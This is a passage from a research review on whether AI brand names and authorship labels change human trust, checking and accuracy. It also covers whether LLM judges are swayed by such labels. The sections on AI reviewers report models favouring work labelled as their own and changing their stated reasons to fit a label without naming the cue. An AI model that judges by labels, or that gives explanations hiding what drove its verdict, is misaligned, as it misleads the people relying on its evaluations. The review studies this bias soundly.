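Pyae's survey, which found no correlation between trust and self-reported checking, is not strong evidence against this route either. Pyae found that five of the 153 respondents gave the same answer to every rating question. Excluding them moved the correlation from 0.01 to −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. Such respondents appear to have matching levels of trust and checking, which pushes the correlation upwards. The corrected figure is still not significant, but it is compatible with a modest tendency for trusting users to check less.

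### Did checking make people more accurate?

If a label reduces checking, the harm depends on how many errors the lost checks would have caught. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more pages from other AI tools tended to give more accurate answers, as did people who sent the chatbot more messages. Opening more ordinary web pages had no detectable association with accuracy.

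The evidence is thin for the researchers' suggestion that checking one AI tool against another may be useful. People who habitually used other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Perhaps the habit reflects some other skill. The association with accuracy was also clear only when the chatbot was right, which is when a second AI tool would presumably have confirmed its answer. When the chatbot was wrong, neither kind of page had a detectable association with accuracy.

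The result for web pages may be specific to these questions. The researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves and chose topics on which online sources conflict. They also took the wrong answer options from common misleading search results. On a question about plant diversity in South America, a Wikipedia page supported the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who opened only one page could easily have found support for a wrong answer. An official page would probably be much more useful for checking a train time or a drug dose.

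People who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so trust had almost no overall association with accuracy. If a brand label raises trust, its effect on accuracy could likewise depend on how often the system is right.

### Can a label increase checking?

A label can lead people to check more. Buchanan and Hickman (2023), in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, registered an experiment in which people judged the accuracy of text written by a human or ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants who wrote it and asked others to guess. Participants could trust the text, reject it or pay for a fact-check.

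Buchanan explains the incentive in Economist Writing Every Day's *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (2023), a blog post. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether a paragraph contained errors, and a fact-check gave them a smaller bonus for certain. The appeal of a fact-check therefore depends on how sure the reader is. Suppose that a correct judgement earns $3, a wrong one earns nothing and a fact-check leaves the reader with $2. The experiment's actual amounts may have differed, but the logic is the same:

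| Reader's estimate that the paragraph is accurate | Expected from trusting | Expected from rejecting | From a fact-check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.70 | $0.30 | $2.00 | Trust |
| 60% | $1.80 | $1.20 | $2.00 | Fact-check |
| 10% | $0.30 | $2.70 | $2.00 | Reject |

Checking is most useful when the reader is unsure whether an answer is right. A label that lowers confidence in the answer from 90% to 60% should therefore increase checking, while one that lowers it from 60% to 10% should reduce it. A prestigious name could also increase checking among people who would otherwise dismiss the answer.

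Participants who saw an author label bought more fact-checks than those who had to guess the author, whether the label said human or ChatGPT, with no clear difference between the two. Those who had to guess trusted text more when they believed a human had written it. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE*, readers who saw a label were also less likely to trust their own judgement of the paragraph's accuracy. Buchanan thinks an explicit label may have made people suspicious. That seems plausible for "written by a human", which people rarely see, but the word "ChatGPT" at the top of a chat window is far more familiar and might not have the same effect.

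The evidence that the two labels had similar effects is weaker. The labels were accurate, so people who saw different labels also read different texts, and differences in the writing could have hidden a difference between the labels' effects. The researchers planned for 150 people to see each label. With groups of that size, if 40% of one group bought a fact-check, they could reliably detect a lower rate in the other group only if it was lower by at least about 15 percentage points.

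Two studies of computer code also found signs of more checking. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written almost all the code before AI coding tools were available, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of "CodeForgeAI", an invented AI tool. Each segment had the label for some participants but not others.

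Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label. The difference was negligible for the simplest segments but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex segment of 25 lines. But their eyes jumped about the same distance between points. The researchers take shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, so they conclude that the label made people spend more time without making them more thorough.

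Participants may also have taken extra time because the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of them used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth to see whether the code matched it. A written specification from a colleague might slow a reviewer in the same way. Khojah and colleagues also planted faults in the code but did not assess whether participants found them, so their results do not show whether the extra time was useful.

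In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers who knew that the code came from a language model were better at validating and repairing it than those who did not know. They also seemed to search through it more, although the difference in one eye-tracking measure of search effort was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.076).

All three experiments tested whether people knew where a text or piece of code came from. None compared a famous AI product with an obscure one, so the results do not show whether the label "ChatGPT" would lead to more or less checking than "an AI chatbot".

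### Can checking and agreement change separately?

Checking can change even when agreement with the advice does not. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, researchers gave 192 people the same AI answers, half of them wrong, to eight difficult medical questions. Some participants saw only the answers, while others also saw one of three displays of the model's uncertainty. One display split each answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each.

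People with that display did less outside checking, but they did not agree with the AI more often. Perhaps they treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up. Another display, which highlighted uncertain words, did increase agreement. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

Yazan and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants used a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis to the same factual answer. This group agreed with wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral version (p = 0.03), but the researchers detected no difference in how many people opened web pages. By a rough conversion, the margin of error runs from a drop of about 17 percentage points to a rise of about 8, so the study could have missed a substantial effect on checking.

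These experiments randomised the presentation and recorded checking, as a brand experiment should. But the effect of an uncertainty score is a poor guide to the effect of a brand name, because the score gives information about a particular answer, while the brand name is the same on every answer.

Some evidence also suggests that people use a familiar name in place of a check. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, in *Who says that's true?*, followed 30 people as they used Google and generative AI to research everyday questions about science, health and food. With AI, many participants checked whether the chatbot had represented its sources accurately, instead of opening several sources and comparing them. They often relied on recognising a website's name, and almost nobody asked the chatbot for evidence. These names belonged to the cited websites, not to the chatbot. The study is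 too small to show how common the habit is, but it suggests that researchers should record which sources people open as well as how many.

### How large would a brand experiment need to be?

Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting an AI tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its output as checked. That is plausible, but none of the eighteen studies in their review table varied the system's name or maker. A researcher could test the claim by giving two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, with a famous name on the system for one group and a plain name for the other, and recording every source that participants opened.

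The earlier figure of about 1,500 people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in checking from 40% to 35%, comes from an approximate formula for n, the number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.40 − 0.35)² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The next bracket is how much yes-or-no outcomes vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Halving the difference therefore requires about four times as many people. Detecting a drop from 40% to 37.5% would take nearly 6,000 per group.

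Existing label studies are much smaller. For several group sizes, the table shows the smallest drop from a 40% checking rate that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting if each person had one chance to check.

| People per group | Label study of about this size | Smallest detectable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Morabito and colleagues | 23 points |
| 200 | Liu and colleagues | 13 points |
| 500 | Landrum and colleagues | 8.5 points |
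| 1,470 | None of those discussed here | 5 points |

Showing that a name makes little difference would take slightly more people. If the name had no effect, an equivalence test would need about 1,640 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of five points or more.

Samples this large are feasible. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants, enough for three groups of about 1,640. Recording checks at that scale would be harder, especially if many people refuse to install a browser extension. Researchers could instead build a search tool into the experiment and log its use, but they would miss searches on participants' phones.

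Asking each person more questions would not reduce the required sample much, because someone who checks everything provides almost the same information each time. If people were as consistent as those in the study by Yazan and colleagues, asking six questions per person would reduce the sample by only about a fifth, to roughly 1,160 per group.

A more efficient design would show each person both names, on different questions. Comparing each person's checking under the two names would keep stable differences in habit from obscuring the effect. Under the same assumptions, about 150 people in total might be enough to detect an average drop in checking of five percentage points. But if the name did not affect people who always or never check, the remaining quarter or so would have to check about 18 points less often to produce that average. Seeing both names could also prompt participants to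 compare them or guess the study's purpose, which people who use one chatbot every day have no reason to do.

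## Why would a name change judgement, and does experience correct it?

Even if an experiment found that people check an AI system less when it carries a famous brand name, that finding would not explain why. There are three main explanations, and which one is right affects whether the effect would last once people had used the system for a while.

A name could change judgement through the placebo effect, making an ordinary answer seem brilliant to someone who expects a brilliant one. People may also use the name as a shortcut, judging an answer by its source when they lack the time or knowledge to examine it. Finally, they may treat the name as evidence. If a company's earlier models were usually right, that is a reason to think its latest one will be too.

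| Explanation | What the name changes | Where the effect should be largest | What experience should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | How good the answer seems | Where quality is hard to judge | Little, because expectations colour the experience too |
| Shortcut | How closely people examine the answer | Where people can't or won't examine it | Little, unless something else exposes the errors |
| Evidence | How accurate people think the system is | Where people know little else about it | Correct the belief, once people learn which answers were right |

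A famous name could affect the same person in all three ways, but each affects checking differently. Someone who treats the name as evidence has estimated how likely an error is and may still check when an error would be serious, while someone who uses the name as a shortcut may never consider how likely an error is.

### Does expecting help from an AI improve anything?

The most direct test for a placebo effect is to describe an AI that doesn't exist. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble letters into English words. Participants read that an AI would track their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. There was no AI, and the puzzles came in random order.

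In the second of two experiments, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved a little over 24 in both cases (61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without it). By a rough calculation, the margin of error is just over two puzzles in either direction, so the gain of three puzzles that participants expected is unlikely, but a gain of one is still possible.

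Doing the puzzles did not correct the belief. Participants' ratings of their own performance fell afterwards by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but they fell about equally with and without the AI, so the gap remained.

Participants who expected more from the AI also tended to do better with it (r = 0.28). This is weak evidence that expectations improve performance, because participants gave an estimate before each set of puzzles, and someone who felt tired before one set might have both expected to solve fewer and solved fewer. If expectations did improve performance, the description should also have raised the average score.

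Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations instead. Their 64 participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, while electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. About half read that the AI had improved people's performance, and the rest read that it had made performance worse and was "unreliable" and "risky". The description made no detectable difference to how many letters participants thought they would get right. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it.

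Some of this optimism probably came from inattention. In a follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description. Those who had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing expected to get about 3 more letters right with the AI than without it. Those who could continue regardless of their answers expected to get about 20 more right. Similarly, a modest name such as "mini" may do little to lower the expectations of someone who barely notices it.

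Kloft and colleagues also report that participants performed slightly better when they thought the supposed AI was on, responding in 604 milliseconds on average rather than 611 and getting 90.1% of the letters right rather than 89.4%. This result looks fragile. The regression allowed for differences in people's overall speed, but not for differences in how much the supposed AI changed it, which can make an average effect look more certain than it is. The published effect size for speed (0.12 standard deviations, in 58 people) implies that a simple comparison of each person's two averages would give a p-value of about 0.4. The effect also did not depend on whether participants later said they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused it.

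*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, used a much more familiar device, an ordinary office mouse. "AI washing" means exaggerating what AI does in a product. For example, some companies sell "AI-assisted" mice that merely have a button for opening a chatbot. In the experiment, each of 28 students clicked on targets with the office mouse under three descriptions: as a plain mouse, as one with "predictive AI", and as one whose AI also used a biosensor.

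| Average | Plain mouse | Predictive AI | AI with biosensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Usability, rated afterwards (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The AI descriptions raised expectations by about two points but made no clear difference to anything else. The lower usability score for the biosensor was significant in one test but not in another that suited the data better. The sample was small, but each student made 675 clicks, so the performance measure is fairly precise. A rough calculation rules out an improvement of more than about 4% in the combined measure of speed and accuracy.

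In interviews, however, students called the "predictive" mouse "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased that it needed smaller hand movements. None suspected a deception.

All three experiments suggest that people expect to do better with an AI, but none gives good evidence that they do. Their results differ on whether this belief affects ratings after use. One possible reason is that people can feel how a mouse moves but can't tell how many puzzles they would have solved without help. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* similarly associates placebo effects with settings where quality is subjective or hard to verify. Many chatbot answers fit that description, since a reader can tell whether a summary is clear without knowing whether it is accurate.

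These experiments can't show whether a placebo effect reduces checking, because the supposed AIs gave no advice that anyone could check. They also compared AI with no AI, not one AI product with another. A label may change what people think of a system without changing how much they rely on it. According to von Felten and colleagues, Leffrang and Mueller found that calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people perceived it but not how they used its advice.

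### Do people read less closely when they trust the source?

Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested the effect of a source's name in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave students at Yale four short articles on disputed topics, each carrying a trusted name for some students and a distrusted one for others. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

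The table covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Net change in opinion is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away.

| Outcome | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions right, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net change in opinion, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
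| Net change in opinion, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned about as many facts from articles under the trusted name as under the other, so the name seems to have affected whether they accepted an article rather than whether they read it. But the lecturer had asked them to read carefully and told them a quiz would follow, so they had little opportunity to skim. The factual questions also didn't test whether students questioned the argument as they read. A chatbot user could likewise read every word of an answer from a trusted product without asking whether it was true.

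The effect on opinion may be larger than any difference between two AI brands would produce, because about 94% of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. Even with that gap, the effect varied by topic. The trusted name had a large advantage on submarines (36% against 0%) but none on the future of cinemas (13% against 17%). The experiment had no group with a neutral source, so it doesn't show whether trusted names made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names made them less so.

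Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, partly because students had become more likely to agree with articles from distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss called this the "sleeper effect". They suggested that people remember a claim but stop connecting it with the source that made them doubt it. If the same happens with chatbots, an unfamiliar name may make users doubtful only briefly. Someone who doubts a claim about vitamins because it came from an obscure app, but doesn't look it up, may remember the claim a month later but not that they doubted it.

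### Do people treat a label as evidence of accuracy?

A famous name suggests that a system is accurate, but people may disagree about how accurate. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, avoided that ambiguity by giving some participants an accuracy figure. The 1,994 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others had no figure. All saw the same predictions from the model.

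Participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate changed their answers to match the model's more often than the others did. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right in 16 of the first 20 cases. Before this feedback, the stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, compared with only 1.4% afterwards.

People had good reason to keep giving the stated figure some weight, because the feedback could not show which description was true. A model that is right 60% of the time will occasionally get 16 of 20 cases right, and so will one that is right 90% of the time.

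In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues gave much more decisive feedback. All 757 participants had read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. Some then learned that it had been right in 11 of 20 cases, and the rest that it had been right in all 20. If the cases are independent, a model with 90% accuracy would get 11 or fewer right in about one of every 17,000 sets of 20, and a model with 60% accuracy would get all 20 right in about one of every 27,000.

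People who treated the figures purely as evidence would have almost stopped relying on them after either result. After the poor result, people who had read 90% no longer followed the model significantly more than people who had read 60%. After the perfect result, people who had read 60% still followed it less. Modest labels may therefore be harder to overcome than flattering ones, and users could give a model called "mini" less credit even when its work is excellent.

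But a flattering label may keep some of its influence. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. The stated accuracy still affected how often people followed the model, even after they learned that it had been right only 55% of the time.

People do not always interpret accuracy figures sensibly. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of how people detect deception, found that any statement of accuracy increased trust in a machine's predictions. Even a figure of 50% did so, though that is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, people trusted the machine about as much as they did with no figure at all. The mere presence of a number seems to have reassured people, which fits the shortcut explanation better than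 the evidence one. Benchmark scores on a product page could have a similar effect, whether high or low.

### What happens when nobody says which answers were right?

Yin and colleagues gave participants a score for the model, but chatbot users seldom get one. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a GPT model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first three experiments, a "helpful" version was right on the first four questions discussed and an "unhelpful" version was wrong on all four. The fifth question tested how far people would follow each version.

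| Experiment | Feedback after each question? | Followed the helpful version | Followed the unhelpful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (participants unsure of their answer) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (participants unsure of their answer) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (participants sure of a correct answer) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (participants sure of a correct answer) | No | 38% | 48% |

People relied much more on the version with the better record when they received feedback, but did not detectably distinguish between the two versions without it. The gap between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant (p = 0.35) and had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so it does not show that bad advisers are more persuasive. In the second experiment, almost everyone followed both versions, which left little room for a difference to appear.

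In the third experiment, both versions argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, where participants had been 95% confident, on average, in the correct one. After learning that the helpful version had been right four times in a row, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer because of it, which may be the most worrying result. Their accurate judgement of its record made them more vulnerable to its first mistake. A well-deserved reputation could have the same effect on people who use it as a reason not to check.

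Participants' opinions of the adviser did not reliably match their behaviour. In the second experiment, they correctly thought the helpful version had made fewer errors, but they were no more likely to follow it. In the first, participants with the unhelpful version rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 after learning it had been wrong every time. Even so, 61% of them accepted its answer on the fifth question.

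People also trusted the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, participants knew it only as "an advisor", though 94% later guessed that it was an AI. On the first question where it disagreed with them, 83% adopted its view, compared with 50% for a human advisor. A famous name could not have raised the 83% by much, though a poor reputation could have lowered it. A famous name might still have reduced checking among people who would have agreed anyway.

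Jones and colleagues also tested an idea related to the shortcut explanation, that people examine arguments more closely when they distrust the source. If so, participants with the unhelpful version should have been better at telling whether its answer to the fifth question was right. In the first experiment, where that answer was right for about half of them, they were no better, and on one of the two measures they were significantly worse than participants with the helpful version (p = 0.042). That comparison involved only 76 people and needs repeating, but it suggests that a bad reputation can make people reject more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to reject.

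### When would a label's effect wear off?

Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's record, not its brand, so their results apply to labels only if people revise a belief they got from a name in much the same way as one they got from experience. If they do, a label should lose influence where people quickly learn which answers were right, and keep it where they don't.

Earlier results are consistent with this pattern but did not test it. Participants in the luggage-screening task could learn about the "expert" machine's frequent errors, and they ended up relying on it less than on the "novice". Kosch and colleagues describe a similar result from Michalco and colleagues, who found that good reviews could raise players' ratings of a video game they enjoyed, but that players rated an unenjoyable game even lower if they had expected a good one. By contrast, the acronym task that Morabito and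 colleagues used had no right answers, which may help explain why using the model narrowed the gap in ratings but apparently did not close it.

On this account, the effect of a label should depend heavily on the task. A programmer whose code crashes knows within seconds that something is wrong. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on diet or pensions may wait years to see a result, and even then could not be sure that the advice caused it.

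For questions like these, looking up the answer is often the only way to get feedback. Jones and colleagues told participants in their experiments not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Outside the laboratory, a name that discourages checking could also keep people from finding the errors that would change their minds about the name.

A simple calculation shows how much this could slow people's learning. Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are wrong, that a check always exposes an error, and that users learn of errors in no other way. Someone who checks 40% of the answers will find an error about once in every 25 answers:

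1 / (0.10 × 0.40) = 25

Someone who checks only 5% of the answers will find an error about once in every 200 answers. At one question a day, that would typically take more than six months, while the person who checks more often would find an error within a month. Checks sometimes miss errors, so both would probably take longer.

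## Are AI reviewers swayed by names too?

Users can check a chatbot's answer by asking another AI tool, which was associated with greater accuracy in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Researchers and companies do the same on a larger scale when they use a language model as an AI reviewer to grade or check another system's output.

A user who pastes in text and asks "Is this answer from ChatGPT right?" gives the AI reviewer the name along with the text. If the name affects the verdict, the check could repeat the bias it should correct.

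### Swapping the names on blog posts

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then picked the best post for each title with no names on the posts, with the right names, and with two sets of wrong names. The table shows how often Claude picked its own post.

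| Name on Claude's post | Name on ChatGPT's post | Claude picked its own post |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.7% |
| Claude | ChatGPT | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT | Gemini | 54.2% |
| Gemini | Claude | 18.5% |

Claude's preference for its own writing fell from 60% to about 18% when that writing carried Gemini's name and ChatGPT's posts, the main competition, carried Claude's. The fall therefore combines a penalty for Gemini's name with a bonus for Claude's, and the researchers would have had to change one name at a time to separate them.

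Gemini's choices suggest that a name's reputation can matter more to an AI reviewer than whether the name is its own. Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11.3% when they were labeled as Gemini's, and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's.

The labels changed choices by up to 50 percentage points but quality ratings by at most 12. Choosing a single winner can exaggerate a small difference. If a reviewer scores two posts at 86 and 84 out of 100, a three-point penalty for the first post's name would reverse the choice. The study also used only ten titles and gives no margins of error, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

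### "Your own" or "another language model"

Real model names make it hard to tell whether a reviewer favors itself or a brand with a good reputation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored these selections from 1 to 7.

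Without labels, seven of the ten reviewers gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of this gap arose because some models made better selections, which other reviewers also scored highly. Two reviewers gave almost everything similar scores. After the researchers excluded those two and adjusted for selection quality and reviewer strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

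With labels, a clear bias appeared. Reviewers scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the label called it their own than when the label credited another model, regardless of which model had really made it. Chae and colleagues then compared these scores with the unlabeled ones:

| Reviewer | Effect of "your own selection" | Effect of "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 | Higher score | Lower score |
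| Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Higher score | No clear change |
| GPT-5.5 | No clear change | Lower score |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Lower score | Lower score |

The individual patterns are less certain than the overall gap because they depend on unlabeled scores that the researchers had already used to choose which selections to compare.

The bias also appeared in reviews of research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10. It raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

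### Medical answers with and without names

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested true names on medical answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered questions that American doctors had asked in their work. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question from first to eighth. The researchers measured self-preference for each answer as:

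bias = average rank from the other seven reviewers − rank from the model that wrote it

For example, if the other reviewers rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is one position. Because all the reviewers rank the same answer, writing well doesn't by itself make a model appear to favor its own work.

On 200 questions, the average self-preference bias was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Showing names reduced the bias by 0.094 positions (margin of error 0.040 to 0.148), or only about 8%. The researchers ran each condition once, so they could not measure how much the rankings would vary if the same models repeated the task.

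This measure can miss a brand effect. If the name "Claude Opus 5" led all eight reviewers to rank an answer one place higher, both terms in the formula would fall by one and the bias would stay the same. The experiment shows that names have little effect on self-preference, but a famous name could still improve an answer's rank with every reviewer. Ansari and colleagues could test this by comparing each model's average rank with and without names.

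### Why the three studies differ

The blog-post and medical results conflict less than they seem to. With true names on the blog posts, Claude picked its own work more often than without names, but ChatGPT and Gemini picked theirs less often. Averaged over the three reviewers, true names reduced the share of choices that went to the reviewer's own post by about nine percentage points, and the medical study also found a reduction. The fall from 60% to 18% came from false names.

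Correctly naming the model that wrote a text may add little when that model is the reviewer, because the text already has features the model tends to favor. Ansari and colleagues suggest that these features are style, formatting and ways of reasoning. This would fit with Chae and colleagues' finding that self-preference disappeared in unlabeled selections that contained no original writing. A false name can conflict with the text's features and pull the verdict in the opposite direction.

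A reviewer could also favor its own medical answer without recognising it, and hiding the name would not prevent this. A model that has wrongly learned that a certain antibiotic is the best treatment will probably recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly.

The wording of the labels differed too. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the model's own, but a model may not recognize its own product name, since most of its training text was written before the product existed. Labels could also affect the results more in some tasks than in others. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5's answers had an average rank of 1.9, compared with 6.5 and 7.0 for the two Qwen models' answers. A small bonus for a name can decide between two similar blog posts but would rarely close a gap that wide.

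A much larger experiment also found mostly small effects from model names. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings of how much four models agreed with short statements on social and political topics. Three of the four agreed slightly less when the prompt credited them with the statement than when it gave no source.

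Nationality mattered more. Crediting statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement from DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international relations. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was credited to "a person" and 0% when it was credited to "a person from China". The model explained the 0% rating by saying that a Chinese person should not hold that view.

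### Are people or models more easily swayed?

Several researchers have given people and models the same material. They compared human and AI authorship rather than rival brands, and their results conflict.

*Label Over Logic?* found that authorship labels swayed people more than AI models. The researchers showed 505 Americans online comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no label at all. Three AI models rated the same comments for logical accuracy on a five-point scale.

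| Reviewer | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is people's average across all the labels, which hardly affected their ratings of sound comments. But the human label made people much more lenient towards flawed ones. People who saw a label that put a human first also spent about 25 minutes on the task, compared with 28 for everyone else, which suggests that a reassuring label can reduce effort as well as change opinions.

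The label changed the three models' ratings little, but people who saw no label separated sound comments from flawed ones more clearly than any of the models did.

Models did respond to labels when asked about trust. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models and 40 people how much they trusted answers to health questions. Every model, like the people, rated the same answers higher when they were labeled as human rather than AI. The people's average ratings are the same as those in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, so both papers probably describe one experiment.

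Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason, because an argument's logic can be judged from the text, while the trustworthiness of a health answer depends partly on who wrote it.

Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. Participants looked at the answer more often when it was labeled "AI", and at the label more often when it was "human". This is some of the most direct evidence that a label can change how closely people read, although rereading can't reveal an error that only an outside source would expose.

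Author labels swayed models more than people in a test of literary style. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people and 13 models pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. Swapping the author labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's passage from 47.8% to 61.5% among people and from 29.8% to 64.1% among models.

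One of the styles banned the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4's passage broke it nine times. Models chose this passage in 29% of cases under its true label and 64% when the label said a human had written it. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the true one (39%), though only about 30 people saw each version. Language models of that period were poor at counting letters, so they may have relied on the label because they could not check the passage themselves. In the radar experiments, people similarly followed the "expert" aid more when the image was poor.

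When Haverals and Martin changed the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", the models' bias toward human work remained about as large. Neither label named a lesser AI, so the result shows only that calling the AI award-winning did not remove the models' preference for human work.

*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing prestige itself. In two experiments with a total sample of 1,260, introductory statements set expectations about suggestions of equal quality. Both people and models gave more favorable ratings when expectations were higher, and the distortion grew as the gap between expectation and actual performance widened. An introduction such as "this comes from the best model available" could plausibly affect an AI reviewer in the same way.

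### Using a second model as a check

The simplest precaution is to paste the answer into a new conversation without mentioning which model wrote it, how advanced that model is or whether the user trusts it. Asking a chatbot to review its answer in the same conversation is riskier, because the conversation shows that the chatbot wrote it. In Chae and colleagues' experiments, that information alone raised scores.

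A user can't rely on an AI reviewer's explanation to reveal a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI reviewers rarely mention the cue that changed their verdict. Haverals and Martin found that models changed their reasons to fit the label. The models praised Queneau's phonetic spelling of a Cockney accent under his own name, but one called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written.

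The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news item about Germani and Spitale's experiment, suggests asking the same question twice, once with the source and once without it. A changed verdict may mean that the name swayed the model, but a model can also give different verdicts on identical prompts. Repeating each version a few times would help show whether the name made the difference.

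Hiding the name does not remove a model's preference for answers like its own, so a reviewer from a different company is usually a better choice. In the medical study, reviewers ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than outside reviewers did. A different company's model may still make the same mistakes as the model it reviews, especially if both were trained on the same misleading web pages.

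The wording of the request also matters, because "Which answer is better?" invites the kind of forced choice that changed most with the labels on the blog posts. It is more useful to ask which specific claims could be wrong and what source would settle each one. If the reviewer questions a drug dose, the user can look it up in an official formulary, where the answer does not depend on either model's name.

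## When is it reasonable to check a reputable system less?

Checking a chatbot's claims, such as a drug dose, takes time, and nobody can check them all. If a famous system makes fewer mistakes, checking it less may be a sensible way to save effort. That depends on how much harm an error would do and how well the system's name predicts the chance of one.

### Weighing the cost of a check

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

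chance of error × loss from an error × chance that checking catches it > cost of checking

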